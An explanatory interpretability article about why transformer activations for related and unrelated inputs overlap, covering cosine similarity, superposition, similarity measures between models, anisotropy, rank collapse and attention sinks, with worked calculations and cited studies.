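# Why related concepts have overlapping activations in transformers

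## What does it mean for two activations to overlap?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. For every piece of a text, each of its layers computes a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) called an activation. Related inputs tend to get similar activations. For example, the vector for "January" is usually closer in direction to the vector for "February" than to the one for "gravel", although nobody programs the model to treat months alike.

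The similarity could come from the transformer's architecture, its training procedure, or regularities in its training text. These causes are hard to tell apart, partly because researchers use "overlap" to mean several different things, and partly because much of the similarity between the vectors for "January" and "February" has nothing to do with months. Unrelated words such as "January" and "gravel" often have fairly similar vectors too.

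### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one learned vector per token, and the model begins by looking up the vector for each token in its input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a running sum. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, and every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

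stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

So the activation at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix, averages the results with weights that depend on how well the positions match, and multiplies the average by another matrix before adding it to the residual stream. The activation at "January" therefore contains information from the words before it, and the same word has different activations in different sentences.

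The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Most transformers also normalise the stream, rescaling it to a standard size, before each layer uses it.

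The unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns the final vector into a prediction. Each token's score is the inner product of its row with the final vector (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts all the matrices so that the token that actually comes next gets a high probability.

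### Vectors, directions and neurons

The plainest sense of overlap concerns whole activation vectors. Two activations overlap if they point in similar directions, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

"Overlap" can also refer to feature directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and many researchers model an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where the w's are directions and the f's are strengths. Two feature directions overlap if they are not perpendicular, in which case reading off one feature also picks up some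 of the other.

Expanding the inner product of two activations shows how these senses are related:

h·h′ = the sum, over all pairs of features i and j, of fᵢ f′ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)

A high cosine can come from the terms with i = j, which are large when both inputs have the same feature, or from the terms with i ≠ j, which are nonzero only when different features have overlapping directions.

Suppose "January" activates a "month" feature and a "first in the year" feature, both at strength 1, while "February" activates "month" and "second in the year" at the same strength. If the three features have perpendicular directions of length 1, the two activations have a cosine of 0.5, entirely because they share the "month" feature. Activations can also overlap without sharing a feature. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows five features in a two-dimensional space, with directions that form a regular pentagon.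 Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an input with only feature 1 and an input with only feature 2 have activations with a cosine of 0.31. This overlap comes from superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

The cosine between two activations isn't enough to distinguish these cases. That also requires knowing the feature directions, which researchers have to estimate in a trained network. One method is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Errors in the estimated directions affect any claim that two of them overlap.

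In the remaining sense, two concepts overlap if the same neurons respond to both. Concepts can share neurons even when their directions are perpendicular. For example, in a space of two neurons, the feature directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both use both neurons, but they are perpendicular because 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions rather than neurons because rotating perpendicular directions is enough to produce neurons that respond to several features. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

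Neuron sharing can still track relatedness well. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for "expert neurons" in three models from Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. A neuron counted as an expert on "cat" if its activity separated 400 sentences about cats from 1,000 sentences about other things better than a set threshold. For each of 1,000 word pairs, they divided the number of experts the two words shared by the number of neurons that were experts on either word. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 with human ratings of how related the words are, compared with 0.84 for agreement between humans. For cosines between final-layer vectors, the correlation with human ratings was at most 0.25.

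That gap is probably weaker evidence of a difference between neurons and vectors than it seems, because the two methods also differed in how much context they had. The expert sets drew on hundreds of sentences per concept, while the vectors came from single words.

### Measures within one model and between two

Cosine similarity compares two inputs inside one model. For a larger set of inputs, the pairwise inner products form a table called the Gram matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is xᵢ·xⱼ, and if all the vectors have length 1, the entries are cosines. A Gram matrix can also be built from feature directions, in which case the off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of features interferes.

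Activations from two models can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. They may have different widths, and even at equal width there is no reason for the 12th coordinate in one to correspond to the 12th in the other. But each model's table of similarities between concepts can be compared. *From Stories to Features* (2026) does this for 1,036 concepts in three models, using the 536,130 pairwise cosines from each model. Comparing tables is also useful between layers of a single model, where the vectors can change while the similarities between them stay nearly the same. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a concept's vectors at two adjacent layers had a cosine of only 0.88 to 0.90, but the tables of similarities between concepts had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99.

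That last figure comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA). As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes it, RSA computes a similarity table for each of two models on the same inputs, keeps the entries below the diagonal so that each pair of inputs counts once, and correlates the two lists. One of the tables can instead hold human ratings or the similarities that a hypothesis predicts.

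Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing networks, is a close relative. In its standard linear form, one subtracts the average activation from all activations in each model, computes the Gram matrices K and L, and takes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is just the cosine between the two tables, read as long vectors. Its value lies between 0 and 1.

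Nearest-neighbour agreement compares only local structure. For each input, we list the k most similar inputs in each model and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs, so a score of 1 means that the two lists contain the same inputs in every case. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) stresses that the score depends on the set-up. For example, it rises to 1 as k approaches the total number of inputs, whatever the models.

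| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave it unaffected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity | Two inputs in one model | Rotation, rescaling |
| Gram matrix | All pairs of inputs in one model | Rotation |
| RSA | Two models or layers, or a model and a prediction | Depends on the similarity score in the tables |
| Linear CKA | Two models or layers | Rotation, rescaling, adding the same vector to every activation |
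| Nearest-neighbour agreement (with cosines) | Two models or layers | Rotation, rescaling |

If a model adds one large fixed vector to every activation, the cosines between activations all go up, but CKA does not change. Two models can therefore have a CKA of 1 and very different cosines between their activations for "January" and "February".

High scores between models also need a baseline. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that different models converge on a shared representation of the world, reports nearest-neighbour agreement that rises only to 0.16, and leaves open whether that is a lot. With k = 10 and about 1,000 items, chance agreement would be about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance but far below the score of 1 that identical neighbours would give. The same trend is very weak in CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes.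 In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making models wider or deeper can by itself inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained. There is no general ground truth for how similar two networks are, so Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, had to construct special cases with known answers to test 24 similarity measures.

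Even within one model, the cosines between activations can change while the outputs stay the same. This happens if one stretches a layer's activations along some directions and builds the reverse change into the next layer's weights. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) did this to a small network trained on handwritten digits. The predictions were identical, but the average cosine moved by 0.13. Roughly eight of the ten nearest neighbours stayed the same (the old and new lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.72). The experiments used small image networks, not transformers.

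I would not conclude from this that cosines are meaningless, and neither does the argument require it.

Training is sensitive to this kind of stretching, so a cosine describes the network that training produced. But another network that computes the same function could have different cosines.

### Common and excess overlap

Common overlap is the average similarity between the activations of unrelated inputs. Excess overlap is the similarity between the activations of related inputs minus that of comparable unrelated inputs. A small calculation shows why we need to treat the two separately.

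Suppose every activation has a squared length of 10 and is the sum of three perpendicular parts. The first part, with squared length 6, is the same for all inputs. The second, with squared length 1, is the same for all months, and each other group of related words has its own version. The third, with squared length 3, is unique to each input. The inner product of "January" and "February" is then 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing by 10 gives a cosine of 0.7. "January" and "gravel" share only the first part, so their cosine is 0.6. Of the 0.7 between "January" and "February", 0.6 is therefore common overlap, which unrelated words also have, and only 0.1 is excess overlap due to their related meanings.

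Subtracting the common part from every activation reduces each squared length to 4. The related pair then has a cosine of 1/4 = 0.25 and the unrelated pair has a cosine of 0. The excess rises from 0.1 to 0.25 because the shared month part, though unchanged, is now a larger fraction of what is left. The effect can be much stronger with a larger common part. If it were 96 instead of 6, the raw cosines would be 0.97 and 0.96, an excess of only 0.01, and subtraction would again give 0.25. Raw excess figures from two models are therefore hard to compare unless their common overlap is about the same.

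In practice, researchers estimate the common part by averaging over many inputs. If they average over only the twelve months, the average also contains the month part, and subtracting it removes what they are trying to study. In the example, the cosine between any two months would then be −1/11. The unrelated pairs should match the related ones in word frequency, length and sentence frame, or the difference between the two sets will reflect those factors instead.

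The overlap shared by all activations can be very large in real models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early debugging run in which averaging activations over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. A single token near the start of the text had an activation so large that it dominated the average. Excluding that position fixed the problem. More generally, activations tend to point in a narrow range of directions, which is called anisotropy.

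### Side effects on neighbouring concepts

Overlap matters to anyone who wants to detect or change a single concept in a model. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, may respond to a neighbour of its target concept, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that users can be overconfident that a probe has captured its target. Steering adds a concept's vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. When Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues steered a Llama model towards sadness in *Stories in Space* (2026), it also rated stories as angrier. Across pairs of emotions, the size of such side effects correlated at 0.65 with distance in a map of the model's own ratings.

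Editing facts has similar problems. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the activations of two facts, then edited one fact and recorded how far the model's output on the other shifted. The rank correlation between cosine and shift was about 0.70 to 0.92 across three models and five editing methods. Deleting a concept also damages related concepts. According to the figures in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), removing the main directions for either sentiment or depression leaves only 67 to 78% of the squared length of the other's main directions. Removing the directions for political leaning instead leaves 82 to 96%.

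### Architecture, training process and data

The architecture is everything engineers fix before training: the width of the stream, the attention and MLP layers, the normalisation, and the running sum. The training process consists of the objective (predicting the next token), the starting weights, and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting weights after each error. The data are the texts, including patterns in which words occur together and in what contexts.

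It may be impossible to assign each cause a percentage of the overlap, because the effects don't simply add up. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which predicts the next token only by multiplying the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. It predicts best when it reproduces how often each token follows each other token. If the stream has as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, the model can give every token its own axis and store the whole table of frequencies in the unembedding matrix. The predictions are then as good as such a model can make them, and the embeddings of "January" and "February" are perpendicular, however similar the tokens that follow them in the text.

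A model with a few hundred dimensions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens can't make all its token embeddings perpendicular, so some have to overlap. "January" and "February" are good candidates because similar tokens follow them. Their overlap then depends on both the data, which make the two words alike, and the architecture, which limits the number of dimensions. Even a model with enough dimensions for perpendicular embeddings may not learn them, since many other sets of embeddings give the same predictions and the training process determines which set the model learns.

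An untrained model, with the normal architecture and random weights, shows what the architecture does without any learning, but not how it affects what the model later learns. In the Pythia models, Fedzechkina and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron overlap and human similarity ratings after a single training step, but strong correlations later in training. This is good evidence that the human-like pattern needs training, but it doesn't show how much a different architecture trained on the same text would have changed the result. They also cite a 2023 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues in which the training data and the objective affected how well models matched human similarity judgements, while architecture and scale had no significant effect. However, two models could match human judgements equally well and still differ greatly in how much their activations overlap.

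## Why do even unrelated inputs get similar activations?

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.04 of zero. But the activations of unrelated inputs often have cosines of 0.5 or more. Training produces some of this overlap, but a network with random weights can also have a lot of it.

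### What one random layer does to a cosine

One simple case is an MLP layer with random weights and no residual connection, so its output replaces its input instead of adding to it. The layer has no biases, the constants that many networks add before the nonlinear function. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Suppose two inputs x and y have length 1 and are perpendicular. Each neuron computes the inner product of its weights w with the input. If the weights are independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then w·x and w·y are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU removes the negative half, which leaves an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Because the two outputs are independent, their average product is the square of this, 1/(2π). The average square of an output is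 1/2, half of what it was before ReLU. In a wide layer, the cosine between the two vectors of outputs is the average product divided by the average square:

(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

So two inputs with nothing in common come out with a cosine of 0.32. The reason is that each neuron's output averages 0.40 whatever the input is, so every output vector contains the same component, a vector with 0.40 in each position. The MLP's second matrix then turns this component into some direction in the residual stream. That direction depends on the random weights and not on the input. (The second matrix is itself random and roughly preserves cosines.)

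The same calculation works when x and y start with a cosine r, which corresponds to an angle of arccos r. Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and y matters. A neuron responds to both inputs if this part points within 90 degrees of each, which leaves a range of π − arccos r radians out of the full 2π. Averaging the product of the two outputs over that range, and dividing by 1/2 as before, gives

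new r = [√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)] / π

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, use this formula, which they credit to Cho and Saul (2009), to predict how similarity grows through a transformer. If two inputs start out perpendicular, the cosine between them is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.68 after four. The formula leaves only a cosine of 1 unchanged, so a deep enough stack of such layers maps all inputs to almost the same direction.

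The effect depends on ReLU treating positive and negative numbers differently. With tanh, the average output is zero because tanh(−2) = −tanh(2), and likewise for every other number. The activations then have no shared component, and perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular on average.

### The cone effect

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called this crowding the cone effect, because the activations occupy only a narrow cone around one direction. They passed 5,000 images and their captions through three trained networks and compared the final activations. The average cosine was 0.56 for a ResNet (a convolutional image network), 0.47 for an image transformer and 0.51 for a text transformer. Even the least similar pair in each network had a positive cosine.

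In a ResNet with random weights, the average was 0.99, so training had evidently spread the activations out. The usual explanation at the time, that uneven word frequencies distort training, can't account for the similarity in an untrained network. The cone also appeared when Liang and colleagues replaced the images and captions with random noise.

They then built simple stacks of random layers, 512 neurons wide, to find the cause. The stacks showed little cone effect without a nonlinear function. With sigmoid, the average cosine reached 0.99 after only two layers. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, usually near 0.5, so the shared component is even larger than with ReLU. For ReLU layers with random biases, Liang and colleagues proved that if two inputs are not already almost aligned, a layer raises their cosine with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider.

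They also started the same network from 25 different sets of random weights and got 25 separate cones. The architecture thus produces a cone, whose direction depends on the starting weights.

### Attention and rank collapse

Attention also makes tokens alike. With small random weights, the scores that measure how well two positions match are all close to zero, so a head attends almost equally to every position it has access to. Each token then receives roughly the average of all the tokens. If the output replaced the tokens' own vectors, they would all become the same vector. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one.

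*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) builds on a proof by Dong and colleagues (2021) that, without residual connections, token representations converge toward one another doubly exponentially with depth. Roughly, each layer multiplies the number of decimal places to which the representations match.

Residual connections slow this down because they keep each token's own vector in the sum. Giorlandino and Goldt follow two quantities through the layers: q, the average squared length of a token's vector, and p, the average inner product of two different tokens. When a head averages over a long text, only what the tokens share survives, so its outputs have squared length p and inner products p (with random output weights of standard size). Adding the old vectors back, multiplied by a residual strength α, gives

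new q = p + α²q  and  new p = p + α²p

The cosine is r = p/q, so

new r = r(1 + α²) / (r + α²)

If tokens start with a cosine similarity of 0.1, one layer without a residual connection (α = 0) raises it to 1. With α = 1, the usual value, the similarity rises to 0.18 after one layer, 0.31 after two, and 0.47 after three. With α = 3, it reaches only 0.11 after one layer.

Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Get Stable* that the starting cosine in real text is above zero partly because words repeat. If a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank, as they assume, then with a vocabulary of 50,000, two random positions hold the same token roughly 1% of the time.

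Residual connections of constant strength slow the collapse but don't prevent it. Noci and colleagues proved that the cosine between tokens still tends to 1 as the number of layers L grows, but stays below 1 if each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√L. Their proof replaces the MLP's nonlinear function with a linear one to isolate the effect of attention. In their simulations, normalising the stream before each layer, as most deep transformers do, also slowed the rise. Kedia and colleagues found that dropout, which sets random entries of the activations to zero, also counters the collapse. With a dropout rate of 10%, an MLP block lowers any correlation between tokens that is above about 0.65. But dropout normally operates only during training, so it doesn't directly lower the cosines that researchers measure afterwards.

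If all tokens collapse into identical ones, how a head distributes its attention makes no difference, so the weights that control attention get no training signal. Giorlandino and Goldt found that a 60-layer model starting in this state failed to learn. Larger starting weights make attention more selective, but if they are too large, each head attends to only a few arbitrary tokens, and training fails again. Working models therefore tend to start with tokens that are neither perpendicular nor identical, but somewhere in between.

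The geometry is less uniform in models that generate text, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The first few tokens average over very few positions, and Giorlandino and Goldt expect collapse only among later tokens.

### How attention and MLPs combine

Rank collapse explains why tokens in the same text become similar, but not why "January" in one text should resemble "gravel" in another, since the averages of two unrelated sets of random vectors are also unrelated. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that attention also contributes to similarity between texts, but only in combination with the MLPs.

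The researchers first ran 2,000 sequences of random tokens through a small, untrained GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and random weights, and recorded which token it ranked as most likely to come next. The token it predicted most often came up 58.5 times as often as the most common token in a purely random draw. With different starting weights, the most frequently predicted token was different. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the top prediction for 10.2% of 10,000 random sequences.

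This happens mostly because the final activations share a direction. A token whose unembedding row also points in that direction gets a high score for every input. In 76 of 100 untrained models, the token most aligned with the average final activation was also the one predicted most often.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the network. To make sure that no two sequences had tokens in common, they used random vectors as inputs. They compared the final activations at the last position of different sequences:

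| Untrained 12-layer model | Average cosine between sequences |
| --- | --- |
| Attention and MLPs | 0.46 |
| MLPs only | 0.25 |
| Attention only | 0.0001 |

Attention alone produces no similarity between sequences, yet adding it to the MLPs nearly doubles their effect. The earlier ReLU calculation shows why. After one random ReLU layer, a fraction 1/π of each vector's squared length belongs to the component that all inputs share, and the rest is specific to the input. Averaging T tokens leaves the shared component as it is, but divides the squared length of the rest by T. The averages of two unrelated sequences then have a cosine of

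(1/π) / [1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T] = T / (T + π − 1)

For T = 128, this cosine is 0.98. Li and colleagues measured the same value in a simplified network with one ReLU layer followed by plain averaging. When they replaced the averaging with a second ReLU layer, the cosine reached only 0.49, as the formula predicts. The complete model stays at 0.46 because its residual connections carry the original, unrelated vectors forward.

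Normalisation adds to the effect indirectly. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is almost a straight line near zero. Without normalisation, GELU's inputs had a standard deviation of about 0.011, too small for its asymmetry to matter. Normalisation raised this to about 0.55, so GELU produced more overlap, even though rescaling a vector doesn't by itself change any cosine.

Li and colleagues describe the preference for certain tokens as robust across architectures, but its size varies widely. The favourite token was the top prediction for 2.6 to 6.75% of random sequences in 12-layer GPT-2-style models, but for only 0.06 to 0.09% in Llama-style models of the same depth and width. A likely reason is that Llama's MLPs are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies a nonlinear function of one random projection of the input by a second, independent projection. The second factor is negative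 as often as positive, so the average output is zero and there is no shared component. As with tanh, perpendicular inputs therefore stay perpendicular on average. The ReLU formula is thus a poor guide to the starting state of models with gated MLPs, which include many recent ones.

To see whether the initial bias survives training, Li and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of web text and compared it with its untrained version. They took the 50 coordinates of the final activation that were most biased before training, and correlated the two models' values at those coordinates over 10,000 random sequences. The correlations were small but consistently higher than with a model that had started from different weights. They then used a more sensitive test on four models trained on the same texts in the same order. They matched each model to its own starting weights, and found no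 significant match in the four mismatched pairs they tried.

This is convincing evidence that some trace of the starting weights remains. But we can infer little from it about how much of a trained model's common overlap comes from those weights, because a faint pattern can identify a model while adding almost nothing to the cosine similarities between its activations.

### Rare tokens and drift

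Training has its own ways of giving activations a shared direction. Gao and colleagues (2019) traced one of them to rare words. It follows from how next-token training adjusts the unembedding matrix. Let h be the final activation at some position, u the unembedding row of a token, and P the probability the model gives that token. One training step with learning rate η changes u by

+η(1 − P)h if the token actually comes next, and −ηPh if it does not.

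A common word gets many changes of both kinds, which partly cancel. A token that never occurs in the training text gets only the second kind, so each step pushes its row away from the current h. If the activations already share a direction, these pushes all go roughly the opposite way, so the rows of unused and very rare tokens drift together.

The activations move as well. The model can improve its predictions by shifting every h away from the rows of these improbable tokens, which lowers all their scores at once. Many models also use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so in these models the drift directly affects the input vectors.

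Biś and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion and found that subtracting the average vector left the activations almost evenly spread. We would expect this if most of the anisotropy came from one vector added to every activation. But this doesn't show that rare tokens are the cause, because subtracting the average would also remove the shared component from random MLPs.

### Anisotropy without rare words

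Rare tokens don't seem to be the only cause, because models without them have the same problem. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested models that read characters or bytes instead of words. There are only 256 possible bytes, so byte models have no long list of rare vocabulary items. All the models still had high average cosines in at least one layer. Models that used only characters or bytes for both input and prediction seemed to be more anisotropic than those that predicted words or word fragments.

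Godey and colleagues next looked at transformers for speech and images, which have no words. In three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers were anisotropic in some layers, but MiT had almost no common overlap, and ViT had little in any layer.

Most convolutional image networks also had low cosines, which seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' figures for ResNets. Godey and colleagues kept the values for all positions in an image as one long vector, whereas Liang and colleagues used the output after the network had averaged over positions. This may explain part of the difference, because averaging strengthens whatever the positions share, as it does in attention.

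Godey and colleagues also asked whether anisotropy always comes with a drift in a common direction. For each model, they checked whether layers with a longer average activation vector had higher cosine similarities between activations. This was true for most models that process word fragments, but not for GPT-2, some speech models or most convolutional networks. They concluded that drift does not always account for anisotropy.

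The missing correlation may reflect changes in the length of activations from one layer to the next. Godey and colleagues used the average activation without first rescaling each activation to length 1, so the length of their average also grows when the activations simply get longer. With rescaling, the average cosine for a large set of activations is almost exactly the squared length of their average, so a high average cosine always means that the rescaled activations share a direction. The paper's character, speech and image models still show that a shared direction can develop without rare words.

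### Drift in queries and keys

Godey and colleagues propose that attention itself tends to give activations a shared direction. An attention head determines how much one position attends to another by computing a query vector for the first and a key vector for the second, then taking their inner product as a score. Attention is sharp if one or two keys score much higher than the rest.

They first tested an untrained block from BERT, an encoder that reads text in both directions. They added the same random vector to every input token and gradually increased its length. As the vector grew, the attention weights became sharper. At every length, the block's outputs had slightly higher cosine similarity to each other than its inputs did.

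Next they followed a BERT model through training. In nearly all heads, the average query and the average key moved into line with each other, pointing the same way in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. In one of the heads where they became opposed, the movement only began after 8% of training. Attention became sharper over the same period.

The alignment between the average query and the average key does not by itself affect how sharp attention is. Each query is the average query plus a deviation, and each key is the average key plus a deviation. The product of the two averages adds the same amount to every score, and attention weights depend only on differences between scores. The average query can still sharpen attention through its product with the keys' deviations, which raises the scores of the same keys for all queries. This requires the average query to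 be long, but it does not need to align with the average key.

Godey and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy, and they did not train a model in which sharp attention was possible without anisotropy.

### The first position

In many trained models, heads often direct much of their attention from positions throughout the input to the first token, even when that token is irrelevant. This pattern is called an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token has useful information. The activation at the first position can also become exceptionally large.

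The first token in a text generator cannot attend to any other token, so if all texts start with the same marker, its activation is the same in all of them. This shared activation can dominate when researchers represent a text by the average of its activations. Suppose the first activation has length 1,000, and nine others have length 10 and are perpendicular to everything else. In the sum, the first activation contributes 1,000,000 to the squared length and the other nine contribute 900 in total. Any two such texts have a cosine of 0.999, whatever they are about. This would explain the cosines of about 1.000 in the debugging run described earlier. But leaving out the first position does not remove the drift in the other activations.

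Li and colleagues argue that attention sinks originate in the untrained architecture. The output of a random head at position i is an average over i tokens, so its variance is proportional to 1/i. Only the first token is not averaged with others, so it stands out before any learning.

To test whether this matters, they trained small Llama-style models with the attention output rescaled to have equal variance at all positions. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than a quarter of its attention on average. Shrinking the outputs at early positions left almost no sinks, while enlarging the outputs at later positions left fewer than in the normal model. The rescaled models predicted Wikipedia text about as well as the normal model, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 21.02 and 21.95, compared with 21.33.

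So transformers can work without sinks, and a small change to the architecture can prevent them. The experiment doesn't quite establish that the starting state is responsible, because the rescaling was part of the attention layer and may also have changed what the models learned later.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Godey and colleagues claim in their title that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. Machina and Mercer (2024) replied with *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, which identifies the large Pythia models as transformers with isotropic embedding spaces, meaning that the vectors spread evenly around the origin. If "inherent" means unavoidable, a single counterexample disproves the claim, and the MiT image model in Godey and colleagues' own survey was already evidence against it. A weaker claim still holds, that many kinds of transformer tend to become anisotropic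 for reasons that go beyond word frequency.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, look for such a tendency in how models learn. Each training step changes a weight matrix by a sum, over tokens, of an error signal multiplied by the activation that entered the matrix. The weights therefore change most along directions in which the activations already vary. Bernas and colleagues argue that the layer then responds more strongly to those directions, so the following updates concentrate on them even more.

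Word frequency still matters in this account. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between later checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. According to Bernas and colleagues, tokens that stay so close to their averages reveal only the few main directions of variation around those averages, and training then reinforces those directions. In the EuroBERT models, which are encoders trained on a balanced mix of languages, the correlation was only −0.2 in one model and 0.1 in another.

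For the main test, they found the few directions along which activations varied most in the first 30% of training. They then compared the size of training updates along these main directions and along an equal number of perpendicular ones. Across ten language models, the squared update per dimension was often at least ten times as large along the main directions early in training. This ratio was usually smaller later. For instance, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6 at the input to the last layer of the larger EuroBERT model.

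Some of this concentration is unavoidable, with or without feedback, because each update is built from activations and so tends to be large where they vary a lot. An experiment that interrupted the feedback during training would be more informative.

The word "anisotropy" also refers to different things in these studies. Bernas and colleagues subtract the average activation before computing the updates, so they test for uneven variation around the average. Godey and colleagues measure average cosines, which depend mainly on the average activation. Activations can have a large average and vary evenly around it. They can also average zero and vary mostly along a few directions, in which case unrelated inputs would often have cosines far from zero, but the positive and negative values would balance out. The 2026 results may therefore explain why activations use few dimensions without explaining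 why the typical cosine is as high as 0.5.

### The effect on related pairs

A direction shared by all activations raises the cosines of related and unrelated pairs alike. For the random ReLU layer, the formula for the new cosine has slope 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is below 1 for every r below 1. The layer therefore always narrows the gap between the cosine of a more similar pair of inputs and that of a less similar pair.

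Suppose one pair of inputs has a cosine of 0.5 and another has a cosine of 0. After the first layer, their cosines are 0.61 and 0.32, and after the second, 0.68 and 0.49. The difference shrinks from 0.50 to 0.29 and then to 0.19. Subtracting the common part after the first layer would give the more similar pair a cosine of 0.43, still below the original 0.5. Random layers of this kind can preserve some of the similarity already present in their inputs, but if the embeddings of two months start out perpendicular, the layers make them no more similar than any other perpendicular pair.

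Rare words may drift together even if their meanings are unrelated, because the push on a token depends on how rarely it occurs. A common word drifts less. This is one reason to match related and unrelated pairs by word frequency. Longer contexts can also make unrelated inputs look related, because averaging over more tokens strengthens the shared component.

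## Do related concepts overlap in an untrained transformer?

The layers of an untrained transformer are random, so they contain no information about what their inputs mean. Related inputs therefore produce more similar activations than unrelated ones only if the inputs already have something in common, which in practice means shared tokens.

### What random weights can pass on

Suppose every token has a random embedding of length 1, and different tokens have perpendicular embeddings. Suppose also that two prompts each have ten different tokens and are identical except for one token. A head that attends equally to all ten tokens computes the average of their embeddings. Each average has a squared length of 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1, and the nine shared tokens give the two averages an inner product of 9 × (1/10)² = 0.09. Their cosine is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. The head then multiplies both averages by the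 same random matrix, which roughly preserves the cosine.

In the residual stream, the cosine at the last token depends on whether the two prompts end in the same token. The stream there is the sum of the token's embedding and the head's output, which the random matrix makes nearly perpendicular to each other. If both prompts end in the same token, the cosine after one attention layer is (1 + 0.09)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.99. If one prompt ends in "January" and the other in "February", only the head's outputs overlap, and the cosine is 0.09/1.1 = 0.08.

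Replacing "February" with "gravel" gives the same numbers. A shared template raises the cosine of every pair of words in it by the same amount, so it doesn't make related words overlap more than unrelated ones.

In an untrained transformer of any architecture, related words that are single tokens overlap no more on average than unrelated ones. The embeddings of all tokens are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping the embeddings of "February" and "gravel" gives another model that was equally likely to be drawn. Averaged over many draws, the cosine between "January" and "February" must therefore equal the cosine between "January" and "gravel" at every layer, whatever the attention and MLP layers compute. The same is true of synonyms. In any one model, some pairs are closer than others by chance, but this favours unrelated pairs as often as related ones.

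Related words can have overlapping activations in an untrained transformer if they share fragments. For example, a tokenizer may split "teacher" and "preacher" into pieces that include a common ending, so the model receives partly identical input. The tokenizer's vocabulary usually comes from frequent strings in a body of text, so data has some influence even on an untrained model.

Longer texts are another exception. Two articles about mortgages probably both contain "loan" and "bank", so even in an untrained transformer their average embeddings are more alike than those of an article about mortgages and one about geology. This excess overlap comes from the words the articles share, and counting those words would reveal it too.

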